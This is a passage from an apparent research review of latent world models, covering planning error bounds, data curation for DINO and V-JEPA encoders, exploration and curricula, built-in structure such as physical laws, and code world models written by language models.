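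You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, turned this into a theorem. Let D(u) be the true distance from the goal after plan u, and D̂(u) the predicted distance. The planner chooses û, the plan with the lowest prediction, while u* is the plan that is really best. If the prediction is never wrong by more than g for any plan under consideration, then

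D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The first and last steps follow from the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because the planner chose û. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2g worse than the best one. In the example, g is 50 metres, so the loss can be at most 100 metres, and the actual loss is 48 metres.

Planning depends on the model's largest error across the candidate plans, but training reduces only the average error over recorded data. A planner's candidate actions can lead to states that appear nowhere in the recordings. You et al. proved that a model can have no error on its training data and an arbitrarily large error elsewhere. In artificial systems with known equations, planning went wrong only when the actions led away from the data and the dynamics were also non-linear. Where the dynamics were linear, a linear model fitted to the data was also correct outside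 it.

They also trained models like LeWorldModel on the two-room and block-pushing tasks. Three training runs on the block task ended with nearly the same prediction error, but their success rates were 78%, 84% and 92%. Across all runs, prediction error had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024). The correlation was 0.62 when they instead measured the accuracy of predictions on states that the planner's plans led to. In one run, the version with the lowest prediction error succeeded 90% of the time, while the version saved just before it reached 98%.

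These correlations are rough because each setting had only three runs, and choosing between models by the better measure gave no advantage over choosing by success. But the theorem doesn't depend on the experiments, and it explains how Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agents could cheat in the dream. You et al. recommend collecting data where the model is wrong, or penalising plans that lead to unfamiliar states. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting served a similar purpose.

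### Shortcuts through walls

The straight-line distance between codes can mislead most JEPA planners, even when their forecasts are perfect. If the code represents positions accurately, the code for a spot just behind a wall will be close to the code for a goal on the other side, although the agent would have to go a long way round to reach it.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of training to LeWorldModel to deal with this. In the first, the model predicts several steps ahead from its own forecasts, as it must when planning. In the second, a small network learns to estimate R(z, z′, h), the probability that the agent can get from code z to code z′ within h steps. The labels come from the recordings. If one state occurred 12 steps after another, the pair is labelled reachable for h = 15 but not for h = 5. The network needs negative labels like the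 one for h = 5, because otherwise it could succeed just by recognising that both states came from the same recording.

The planner can then favour plans that pass through states from which the goal is within reach in the remaining time. On a task in which a wall separates the agent from its goal, success rose as they added each part:

| Training and planning | Success, wall task |
|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with the same amount of extra training | 52.8% |
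| Predicting several steps ahead | 69.6% |
| Estimating reachability | 60.0% |
| Both | 74.8% |
| Both, with reachability also used in planning | 83.6% |

Scores on the two-room, arm and cube tasks rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, and the block-pushing score didn't improve. This fits the explanation, since straight-line distance misleads most where there are obstacles. The improvement from multi-step prediction is harder to reconcile with the view of You and colleagues that training on recorded data can't fix errors outside that data. Such training may still help by stopping small errors from building up along a plan.

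The reachability labels are approximate. A recorded path may take 12 steps to reach a place that was four steps away, and the network would then learn that the place is out of reach for small budgets. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining evidence from several recordings.

### When the task changes midway

*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynaGoal, a benchmark in which conditions change during the task. The target of the pushed block drifts and then reverses direction, the targets for the two-joint arm and the cube jump to new places, and the doorway between the two rooms slides back and forth. The models had trained only on the ordinary versions of these tasks. The simulation also keeps running while the agent plans, so a slow planner acts on outdated information and can fail even if it works well when the simulation pauses for planning.

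Their own method, Fast-JEPA, is designed to plan quickly. A network trained on demonstrations first proposes a plan, using the world model's forecasts to choose each group of actions. The planner then compares variations on that plan. For each variation, the world model predicts the final code directly instead of predicting every step in between.

| Method | Standard tasks | Shifting tasks | Planning time, shifting tasks |
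|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 82.4% | 1.8% | 768 ms |
| INTACT, with extra search | 96.3% | 35.3% | 115 ms |
| INTACT | 95.6% | 56.3% | 25 ms |
| Fast-JEPA | 96.5% | 73.8% | 13 ms |

Much of LeWorldModel's fall from 82.4% to 1.8% may be due to slow planning rather than a failure to generalise. On the arm task, each action lasts 0.04 seconds, so about 19 actions pass before LeWorldModel has a new plan, while Fast-JEPA has one in less than the time of a single action. The effect of planning is clearer in INTACT, a rival method with two versions that both succeed on about 96% of the standard tasks. The versions use the same trained network, so the difference of 21 percentage points between their results on the shifting tasks can only come from how they plan.

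Speed doesn't fully explain Fast-JEPA's results either. When Zhang and colleagues imposed the same delay on every method, Fast-JEPA still did best on three of the four tasks at each delay they tried, including no delay. But its success on the arm and cube tasks fell sharply as the delay grew.

The drop from 96.5% to 73.8% also reflects several changes at once. Some of the shifting tasks require the agent to stay at the goal for 25 steps, and others require it to reach two targets in turn. Both are harder than reaching one target once. The objects, their appearance and the laws of motion mostly stay the same, so DynaGoal tests whether an agent can react in time more than whether a model's concepts extend to a different world.

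Even the high standard score is weaker evidence about the world model than it seems, because most of the success depends on a network that learned which actions demonstrators took. The plan this network proposed succeeded 93.8% of the time without any search over variations, while the search without a proposal succeeded 68.2% of the time. However, the network also relies on the world model's forecasts.

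### Tracing a failure to its cause

A model can fail a test for several reasons, so failure alone doesn't show whether its latent code lacks a concept. The training data may never have distinguished the true rule from a false one, for example if every blue object was square. A simpler description may have been enough to meet the training objective, as an ellipse is enough to predict an orbit. Or the planner may have misused a model that was good enough. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one component and hold the others fixed.

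The taxi study varied the training data by using three kinds of routes: shortest paths, approximately shortest paths and random walks. According to MIT News, transformers trained on random choices formed more accurate world models, perhaps because their training data contained a wider range of possible next steps. So at least part of the map's inaccuracy came from the choice of training routes, not from next-token prediction itself.

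Correcting a model can help show which part of it is at fault. For new block shapes, Wang and colleagues got about the same improvement whether or not they let the encoder change, which suggests that the code already described the new shapes well enough and the predictor was wrong. For changed visuals and new mazes, correcting only the predictor worked less well, so some of the fault lay in the encoder.

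*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) separated the model from the search by giving four world models the same 300 action sequences at each of 256 starting states per task, after recording each sequence's actual outcome. The models only had to rank the sequences, so differences between them could not come from one planner finding better candidates. But ranking a fixed list is easier than planning, because a model that ranks 300 given sequences correctly may still have an error that a longer search would find.

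## Experiments that change the data: curation, exploration and curricula

Transformers trained on random routes through Manhattan formed a more accurate map of it than those trained on efficient routes. Klindt and colleagues' encoder recovered a simulated arm's joint angles from one set of pictures but not from another. In both experiments only the data changed, not the training objective, so some of a representation's usefulness may come from the choice of data rather than from compression.

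Curation means selecting from existing recordings. For the driving game, someone might delete footage of a parked car and keep equal numbers of left and right bends. Exploration collects new data through the agent's own actions, so an agent that leaves the road on purpose will record how the car handles on grass. A curriculum sets the order of training, for example by starting with wide, straight roads and adding sharp bends once the agent drives well enough.

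### Choosing images by example

Meta's DINO encoders learn from unlabeled images, and world models such as DINO-WM predict the codes these encoders produce. During training, a network receives one crop of an image and has to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for another crop. It also has to match the copy's output for patches that only the copy receives, which is a form of latent prediction.

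Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, assembled the images for the second version in four steps:

1. They collected 1.2 billion distinct images from web pages, leaving out unsafe ones.
2. They removed near-duplicates, including near-duplicates of any picture in their tests.
3. They used an existing encoder to turn every image into a code.
4. For each picture in several established collections, they usually retrieved the four web images with the closest codes. For small collections, they drew from clusters of similar images instead.

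The established collections, or seeds, included sets of landmark pictures and ImageNet-22k, which has 14 million pictures that people had sorted into about 22,000 categories. The procedure ignores these categories, but people chose what the seeds contain.

The selection process produced 142 million images. To test whether the selection mattered, Oquab and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps on 142 million random images from the same web source and, separately, on ImageNet-22k alone. Higher scores are better.

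| Test | Random web images | Curated images | ImageNet-22k alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects (ImageNet) | 83.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Difficult photographs of objects | 59.4 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Finding a landmark | 54.3 | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Plant and animal species (2018) | 68.0 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| Types of place | 67.2 | 67.6 | 67.0 |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene | 48.5 | 47.7 | 46.6 |

Curation may have produced these gains by introducing human concepts into the representation, or only by supplying the variety that any learner needs. Oquab and colleagues favour the second explanation because scores improved on both the species and place tests, even though the collections behind those tests played no part in choosing the training images.

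The species result is weaker support than it seems, because ImageNet-22k has many categories of plants and animals. Training on it alone produced more than 90% of the gain with a tenth as many images, so the improvement may reflect what ImageNet's makers chose to collect. Curation also hardly helped with places, and the random images gave a slightly better representation for labelling every pixel.

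### Balancing without seeds

*Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo et al., 2024) proposed a method that needs no seeds. It aims for a balanced sample, because some subjects are much more common than others in web images. If a collection has a million pictures of cats and 1,000 of tractors, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two tractors, while a balanced sample will contain 1,000.

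Ordinary clustering only partly fixes this. K-means, a standard algorithm, places most of its clusters where there are most images, so cats might get hundreds of clusters and tractors one. Vo and colleagues therefore cluster the centres of the clusters, then cluster the new centres, and so on. Each level spreads the centres more evenly over the subjects. They then draw images evenly from the top of this hierarchy down. On web images, satellite images and text, the resulting data gave better codes than uncurated data, and codes at least as good as those from manually curated data.

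The third DINO model allows a more direct test of the two readings. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started from about 17 billion public Instagram images and trained one model on each of four versions of the data. The mixture in the last row combines balanced images, images retrieved with seeds, and established data sets. A tenth of the training steps for that mixture use only ImageNet.

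| Training data | ImageNet | Objects in unusual settings | Species (2021) | Landmarks (Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved with seeds | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Balancing the data alone gave 97% of the mixture's gain over raw data on landmarks and about two thirds on species, but only a quarter on ImageNet, whose categories the seeds cover. This suggests that much of curation's benefit comes from variety, and that human choices add most when a test resembles the seeds.

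Balance may matter less for tasks that need a prediction at every pixel. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) used seeds to select most of its 161 million images and skipped the rebalancing. Its model matched or surpassed models trained on the DINO collections on these tasks, although the training methods also differed.

### Curating video

V-JEPA 2 is Meta's successor to the video model V-JEPA. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) curated the model's largest source of training data, about 1.4 million hours of YouTube video. They cut the videos into 316 million scenes of at least four seconds, encoded the middle frame of each with DINOv2, and grouped the scenes into 1.5 million clusters. They then encoded four smaller video collections the same way and kept only the clusters that matched at least one video from those collections, which left 115 million scenes.

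They also adjusted how often training draws on each cluster c:

w_c = Σ_d w_d × N_{d,c} / N_d

Here N_{d,c} / N_d is the share of collection d that falls in the cluster, and w_d is the weight of that collection. The weight was 0.7 for Kinetics, which has videos of human actions, and 0.125 for Something-Something, which has videos of hands moving objects. A cluster with 1% of the Kinetics videos and 2% of the Something-Something videos would get a weight of 0.0095.

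Assran and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters and one with a billion on the curated and uncurated versions. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on the frozen codes.

| Test | Smaller model, uncurated | Smaller model, curated | Larger model, uncurated | Larger model, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 82.9% | 84.6% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Something-Something | 70.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 74.8% |
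| COIN (instructional videos) | 83.2% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | 80.6% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 81.7% |

Across six tests, curation raised the smaller model's average by 1.4 points. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, but the curated version trained on about a third as many scenes.

The pattern fits well with the reading that curation smuggles information about the tests into the training data. The tests that improved were Kinetics, Something-Something and COIN, three of the four collections that guided the selection. Accuracy barely changed on ImageNet, which did not guide it. Assran and colleagues kept the test videos out of the training data, so the models had not memorised the answers, but the selection favoured scenes like those in the tests.

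The benefit of curation also appeared late in training. When Assran and colleagues combined the YouTube scenes with images and hand-picked videos and trained the larger model for longer, the curated and uncurated versions improved together for about 180,000 steps, and then the uncurated version got worse. A short experiment can therefore underestimate the benefit of curation. However, all of these tests measure recognition, and a representation that makes actions easier to recognise may not make their consequences easier to predict.

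### Agents that look for surprises

An agent that collects its own experience has no pool of recordings to filter. It can instead act in ways that fill gaps in its world model. Plan2Explore, which Ramanan Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with a Dreamer agent and several small networks that all predict the next code. Its reward is the amount by which they disagree:

r = Σₖ ‖μₖ − μ̄‖² / (K − 1)

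where μₖ is the prediction of network k, μ̄ is the average prediction and K is the number of networks. Suppose five networks predict the car's speed after it drives onto grass as 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h. The reward is 250. If they predict 29, 30, 30, 30 and 31 km/h for a stretch of road, it is only 0.5, so the agent heads for the grass.

Like Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, a reward for disagreement between the networks doesn't keep drawing the agent to random noise, because with enough data all the networks converge on the same average prediction. Plan2Explore can also estimate disagreement in imagined situations, so it can plan a route to somewhere it has never been.

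In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2023), Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues tested how useful such exploration is. The benchmark has four tasks for each of three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and an arm called Jaco. An agent first explores for two million frames without rewards, then has 100,000 frames to learn a task. Scores are relative to those of an agent trained on the task in the ordinary way.

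| Agent | World model | Practice without rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQv2 | No | No | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | Yes | No | 28.2% |
| Disagreement | No | Yes | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6% |
| Rajeswar and colleagues' agent | Yes | Yes | 93.6% |

Disagreement and Plan2Explore use the same kind of exploration reward, so most of the performance gap between them probably comes from Plan2Explore's world model. An agent without a world model mainly learns to collect that reward, which the later task doesn't provide, whereas a world model learns how the robot moves, which is the same in every task. When Rajeswar and colleagues tested the parts separately, keeping the world model trained during exploration helped most, while keeping the critic, which had learned to value exploration, always hurt performance.

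This is good evidence that a model can learn something reusable without being told the goal. It is less clear that the agent has to seek surprises, because random actions were among the better ways to collect data for the arm. Methods that directed the agent toward prediction errors or varied data did better for the two walkers. The advantage over random data was also large when the researchers later added mild or moderate disturbances, such as delays and changes to the robot's body.

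Even the models trained on exploration data were incomplete. An agent given a reward predictor in advance could plan in its model before practising the task, but it did much worse than after the extra 100,000 frames. The more a model's predictions changed during those frames, the worse the original model was for planning compared with the updated one (a correlation of −0.62). The benchmark is also a fairly easy test, because the robot and its surroundings are almost identical in both phases.

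Researchers have also tried using prediction error to choose recordings. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) used the errors of a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder to find driving footage worth reviewing. The score performed well across several data sets but no better than chance within a single one, because it was detecting which data set a clip came from. A classifier trained with labels on the encoder's codes did find the useful clips, so the codes held information that prediction error alone didn't pick out.

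### Changing the quality, amount and variety of experience

The benchmark varies how an agent explores, but not much else about its data. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the data's properties by generating 23 reward-free datasets. They trained PLDM, a JEPA that plans towards a goal, and five methods without a world model. Four of these learn to reach goals directly. The fifth, HILP, learns a code in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them.

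In most of the experiments, a dot starts in one of two rooms connected by a door and has to reach a goal in the other. In the standard recordings, the dot keeps moving in roughly the same direction, and about 35% of its paths go through the door. Another set of recordings, also totaling three million steps, has no paths through the door.

| Method | Standard recordings | No path through the door |
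|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC (imitation) | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The world model, PLDM, did worst when good data was plentiful, but it improved relative to the other methods as the data got poorer. Trained on only a few thousand recorded steps, it succeeded almost half the time, more often than any of the others. PLDM and HILP held up best when the dot changed direction at random on every step and so stayed near its starting point. Random movement still shows what each action does, which is all a world model has to learn, even though it doesn't show how to reach a distant goal. The same two methods also coped when each recording lasted 16 steps, although the longest journeys take about 90.

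Missing data hurt PLDM more than aimless data did, and its success fell by more than half when no recording crossed the door. HILP still scored perfectly on the same recordings, so the structure of a latent representation can sometimes make up for such a gap. The same structure may not suit every task, since PLDM did better than HILP when the task changed from reaching a goal to escaping a pursuer.

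Sobal and colleagues tested the effect of data variety by training on a million steps drawn from 5, 10, 20 or 40 small maze layouts. Every method could solve a single familiar maze at least 97% of the time, but only PLDM did well on new mazes, even after training on just five layouts. All the training data came from random actions rather than skilled demonstrations.

For the two-room task, Sobal and colleagues tuned PLDM's loss weights separately for each set of recordings but left most of the other methods' settings at their defaults, which may have favoured PLDM. PLDM also took about 100 times as long per episode as a method without planning. Random movement covers a small maze far better than it would cover a city, so in a larger world a person or an algorithm has to choose where the agent goes.

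### Ordering the tasks

Curricula in reinforcement learning usually order tasks, while those in other fields order examples, according to the survey *Curriculum Learning* (2021). Some systems also invent the tasks. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts with a simulated walker on flat ground. It randomly changes the course, for example by adding gaps or stumps, and keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It periodically tries walkers on each other's courses and moves them to the ones where they do well.

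POET's walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not cross. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler curriculum that moved step by step from flat ground towards one of these courses, but it often failed. Transferring walkers between courses was essential, because a skill learned on one course could unexpectedly be what another required.

DeepMind's 2021 XLand applied the idea to three-dimensional worlds with millions of tasks. Its training process selected tasks that the agent could sometimes but not always solve. DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent used a larger version of XLand, and its experiments better isolate the effect of the curriculum. The researchers trained the same kind of agent on the same pool of tasks, either drawing tasks at random or using one of two rules that favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Both rules beat random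 choice. The scores measure how quickly an agent adapts to a new task, not what its internal code represents.

Marc Rigter and colleagues used a curriculum to train a world model in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). Their agent can collect data in many versions of an environment, such as different terrains, and it spends more time in those where it estimates its model is least accurate. The aim is to reduce the model's worst error across environments, because a later task might take place in any of them. The curriculum made agents more robust and better at handling new environments than choosing environments at random did.

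V-JEPA 2 uses a simpler curriculum, or ordering of training examples. It trains on clips of 16 small frames for 240,000 steps, then on clips of 64 frames, at the same or higher resolution, for the last 12,000. Assran and colleagues estimate that this takes about an eighth of the computing time of using long, high-resolution clips throughout. They didn't train a model that way for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the order improves the code. Oquab and colleagues made such a comparison with images, and found that a short high-resolution phase at the end produced codes almost as good as those from high resolution throughout, with a fraction of the computation.

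### Learning from a child's view

Video from cameras on infants' heads can test what models learn from natural experience that nobody has filtered by subject. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained encoders without labels on about 200 hours of this video from one child, recorded over two years. On average, the best encoders reached about 70% of the performance of a strong encoder trained on ImageNet. They learned broad categories and could locate objects, although their codes focused less on objects than ImageNet-trained codes did. Generative models trained on the same video could fill in the rough outline and colour of a partly hidden object, but did poorly on finer details. Video from two other children gave similar results.

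Models can evidently learn categories such as these without a curator, but they still perform much worse than models trained on curated data. In 2024, Bria Long and colleagues released BabyView, a larger collection of children's head-camera video, and found that models improved with more of it but the gap remained, especially at visual tasks.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added language by training a network on 61 hours of one child's video, together with transcripts of what people said to the child. The transcripts explicitly introduced human concepts into the training data. Given a word, the network chose the matching picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

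These studies test recognition more than knowledge of how things behave. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) examines that knowledge by measuring video models' surprise at impossible events. It includes a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from the 868-hour BabyView dataset, and another of similar size trained on 472 hours from three children. The comparison models trained on web video have about seven times as many parameters, so a difference in results could come from size as well as data.

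The networks receive only video, and even a perfect recording would leave out part of an infant's experience. A child selects its own data by turning to look, picking things up and dropping them, and it knows which action led to each result.

### Who decides what counts as variety

The seed-free method supports the view that curation mostly supplies variety, but it still depends on human choices. *DINOv3* used DINOv2 to measure which images were similar, and DINOv2 had been trained on images selected partly by using collections that people had put together. *SigLino* (2025) then used a DINOv3 encoder to balance a set of 200 million images. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) objects that the DINOv2 procedure, though described as self-supervised, still needs a large labelled data set for matching. The procedure doesn't use the labels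 themselves, but it does rely on people's choice of images, so that part of the objection is fair.

World models can inherit these choices. In *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) build a world model on frozen DINOv2 codes, so it has information about objects and scenes before it learns about motion. They found the codes too detailed for control, since a robot crossing a room doesn't need to know the colour of the walls. They therefore compress the codes and train part of the result to match the robot's joint positions and similar readings. The final code thus depends on which images people chose for training DINOv2 and which physical quantities they chose for the code to follow.

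A cleaner test would balance the images using an encoder trained only on raw data, keep the number of images fixed, and measure concepts that no seed collection covers. Any gains that remained could not come from human categories. But the balance would still depend on which differences the encoder represents. Hu's encoders gave similar codes to tipped and upright cups, and a method that relied on such codes could not detect that its collection contained hardly any tipped ones.

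## Experiments that build in structure: logic, programs and objects

Balancing a data set can't help with a distinction that the balancing method doesn't account for. Another approach is to build some structure into the model before it learns. There are theoretical reasons to try this. Observations alone usually don't determine the world variables, and which description is shortest depends on the language used to write it. People who favour built-in structure argue that compression finds useful concepts only after a designer has ruled out most of the alternatives.

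The table orders the common kinds of structure roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Structure | What the designer assumes | Example from the driving game |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness or sparsity | Nearby states have similar codes, or each change involves few quantities | Steering changes the heading and little else |
| Objects | Separate things follow shared rules | Each car has its own code |
| Symmetries and physical laws | Some changes make no difference, or some quantity stays constant | A left bend works like a mirrored right bend |
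| Programs | A short piece of code can compute what happens next | "On grass, halve the speed" |
| Formal logic | The world consists of true and false statements, which actions switch | Braking makes "the car is moving" false |

It is debatable how much writing a world model as a program restricts it. The restriction is strong in practice, because the program needs named variables and exact rules, but it rules out very little in principle, because a program can compute anything computable.

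### Making actions predictable

Pressing the accelerator has much the same effect wherever the car is. Saanum, Dayan and Schulz (2024), in *Simplifying Latent Dynamics with Softly State-Invariant World Models*, turned this observation into a mild penalty. Their model predicts the change in the code in two steps:

hₜ = f(zₜ, aₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = zₜ + d(hₜ, aₜ)

It then minimises

‖zₜ₊₁ − ẑₜ₊₁‖² + β‖hₜ‖²

together with one of the usual guards against collapse. The current state can affect the predicted change only through h, and the second term makes that expensive. Suppose a game character moves one square to the right whenever the agent presses "right", unless there is a wall. Then h only has to carry whether a wall is in the way. Without the penalty, the encoder could lay out the squares so irregularly that the same button changed the code differently on each one.

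Saanum and colleagues added this penalty to existing agents and changed little else, so the comparisons isolate its effect fairly well. Across 26 Atari games, the average score rose from 61.5% to 67.1% of a human player's. A planning agent improved on four of five control tasks. The penalised model also performed better than the unpenalised version on noisy images and on scenes with fewer objects than those in training.

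The penalty didn't help in Pong, where the opponent's paddle moves whatever the agent does. In Boxing, which also has an opponent, a weaker penalty worked better. As a remedy, Saanum and colleagues exempted half of the code from the penalty. They also had to choose the penalty's strength, β, for each setting, using values from 0.0000001 to 5.

### One code for each object

An object-based model encodes each object in a scene as a separate short code and applies the same small prediction network to all of them. With nine objects there are 36 pairs that might collide, but the model has to learn about collisions only once. Thomas Kipf, Elise van der Pol and Max Welling tested such a model in 2019 on scenes with a few simple shapes. Its forecasts stayed almost perfect ten steps ahead, but became much worse when the researchers replaced the separate codes with a single joint one.

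However, separate codes may not be essential. Saanum and colleagues tested their single code with the penalty on harder versions of the same scenes, with nine objects, and it was also close to perfect at ten steps. Each action in these scenes moves one object by one square, which suits their assumption about actions particularly well.

Real pictures are harder to divide into objects, because it isn't obvious whether a puddle or a shadow counts as one. Early methods that found objects by reconstructing pixels worked mainly on simple synthetic scenes. In 2022, Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues extended the approach to everyday photographs by reconstructing the codes of a pretrained DINO encoder rather than pixels. The built-in structure worked on these photographs because the encoder, a general learner, had already processed them.

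### From ellipses to forces

A physical law is a stronger assumption. In 2019, Sam Greydanus and colleagues trained a network to output one number, the energy H, from a system's position q and momentum p. They then calculated the motion from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Whatever function the network learns, the energy stays constant, because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

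This is right for a pendulum without friction and wrong for a braking car, whose brakes turn its energy of motion into heat.

*From Kepler to Newton* tests how little a designer has to assume for a transformer to find the law of gravity. In the original orbit study, the transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 intervals, and each interval started with an unrelated random code. Even after training, a linear probe recovered positions from these codes with an R² of only 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute from codes that distort positions this much.

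Giving the network plain numbers removed this problem, but small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training fixed that. The network then predicted orbits well, but still by fitting ellipses.

The last change was to let the network use only the two most recent positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

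r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network only has to compute the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. The table shows how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity.

| Positions the network can use | R², force | R², shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

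The network with the longer history predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer choosing by prediction error would therefore have rejected the network that represented the force almost perfectly. This is some of the most direct evidence against the assumption that better prediction produces truer concepts.

The restriction to two positions is simple, but the people who chose it already knew Newton's laws. The researchers found the force with probes because they knew to look for it. The paper only speculates that the force-based network would do better on unfamiliar orbits.

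### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a world model as ordinary code. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that works in a loop:

1. The agent acts and records each state, action, next state and reward.
2. A language model writes Python functions that compute the next state and the reward.
3. The agent runs these functions on its records, and the language model revises them where they are wrong.
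4. A planner uses the program to look for actions that lead to reward, and the agent tries them.

Fitting the records isn't enough early on. If the agent has never received a reward, a very short program in which nothing is ever rewarded fits them perfectly. Tang and colleagues therefore require the program to be optimistic, meaning that the planner must be able to find a way to reach a reward in it. On grid worlds and planning tasks, their agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and it adapted to new environments by editing its code. Planning also takes little compute, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because running the finished program needs no further calls to the language model.

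Other systems search more widely for a good program. The method in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) explores a tree of edits to the program. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), it keeps the versions that best explain the recorded transitions.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combine many small programs instead of writing one large one. Each program i gives a probability pᵢ to every possible outcome o, and the model multiplies them:

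p(o) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(o)^θᵢ

The weights θᵢ come from fitting the agent's records. Suppose a rule with weight 1 gives a ball an 80% chance of flying straight on and a 20% chance of bouncing. Another rule, with weight 2, applies to balls that touch a paddle and gives chances of 10% and 90%. For a ball that touches a paddle, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for flying on and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for bouncing, so the combined model gives the bounce a probability of about 95%.

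*PoE-World* tested this on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, where reward is very rare, after a short demonstration of each game. It also tested new versions with the objects rearranged. In Montezuma's Revenge, its agent was the only one to earn any reward in either the original or the rearranged version, and it earned reward in both, although the demonstration contained none. The model was still far from exact, with a reported accuracy of 0.31 in one prediction test, against 0.10 for WorldCoder. It also received lists of objects instead of pixels, so the hardest part of the encoder's job was already done. *CASSANDRA* (2026) adds that such models remained untested in complex environments with a lot of randomness.

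### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

Games offer a simpler source of structure because their rules already exist in words. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, a language model translates the rules and some recorded games into a Python program, which a search algorithm uses to choose moves. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes the functions such a program needs to compute the next state, the legal moves, the payoffs and what each player can observe. For games with hidden cards, another function must generate complete histories that fit what a player has observed.

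A program correctly translated from an environment's written rules generalises far better than a trained network. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared the two on tests that covered every branch of the rules. The program was right every time, even at 100 times the original scale. A small neural network trained on 10,000 recorded steps got 50% right at the original scale and none at ten times that scale. Because the program was given the rules, this comparison measures the ability to translate rules into code more than the ability to discover them.

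The same experiment shows that checking a model against experience can be misleading. A method that looked up the most similar recorded step reproduced all eight test runs exactly, but got only 30% of the rule tests right. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found similarly that a program can predict randomly played games correctly and still not be good enough to play with. An error in a rule that matters in one random move out of 10,000 barely affects accuracy, but a skilled opponent may use that rule in every game.

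Programs with correct syntax and sensible behaviour often still have the wrong structure. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared 134 working game models written by language models with reference versions, and only 28 matched exactly. The language models mostly added structure that wasn't in the reference. When they repeated the same task three times, only 4 of 45 combinations of language model and game matched every time.

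### Learning the rules by experiment

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can discover rules for itself. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, each defined by a short program that the agent never receives. The agent first explores without rewards and can restart the world at any time. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a recording, reach a target arrangement, or notice when a rule changes.

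Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including Claude 4 Sonnet and o3. People outscored the models in every environment and on every type of task. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which compared the 80th percentile of 20 human attempts at each problem with a single attempt by each model. Much stronger models have appeared since.

The differences in behaviour are more informative. People restarted every world at least once and often repeated the same actions afterwards, as if to test a hypothesis. Claude never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also tended to keep using a rule after recognising that new observations contradicted it. A program written from such exploration would have the same gaps. These results come from language models that reason in text, so they don't show how well a trained latent code would do.

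### Logical rules from unlabelled pictures

Of the three approaches, formal logic assumes the most structure. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, which learns logical rules only from pairs of pictures showing a puzzle before and after a move, without labels for the moves. An autoencoder turns each picture into a code of zeros and ones, and Latplan treats each bit as a statement that is either true or false. A program called a classical planner then uses the rules to search for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal.

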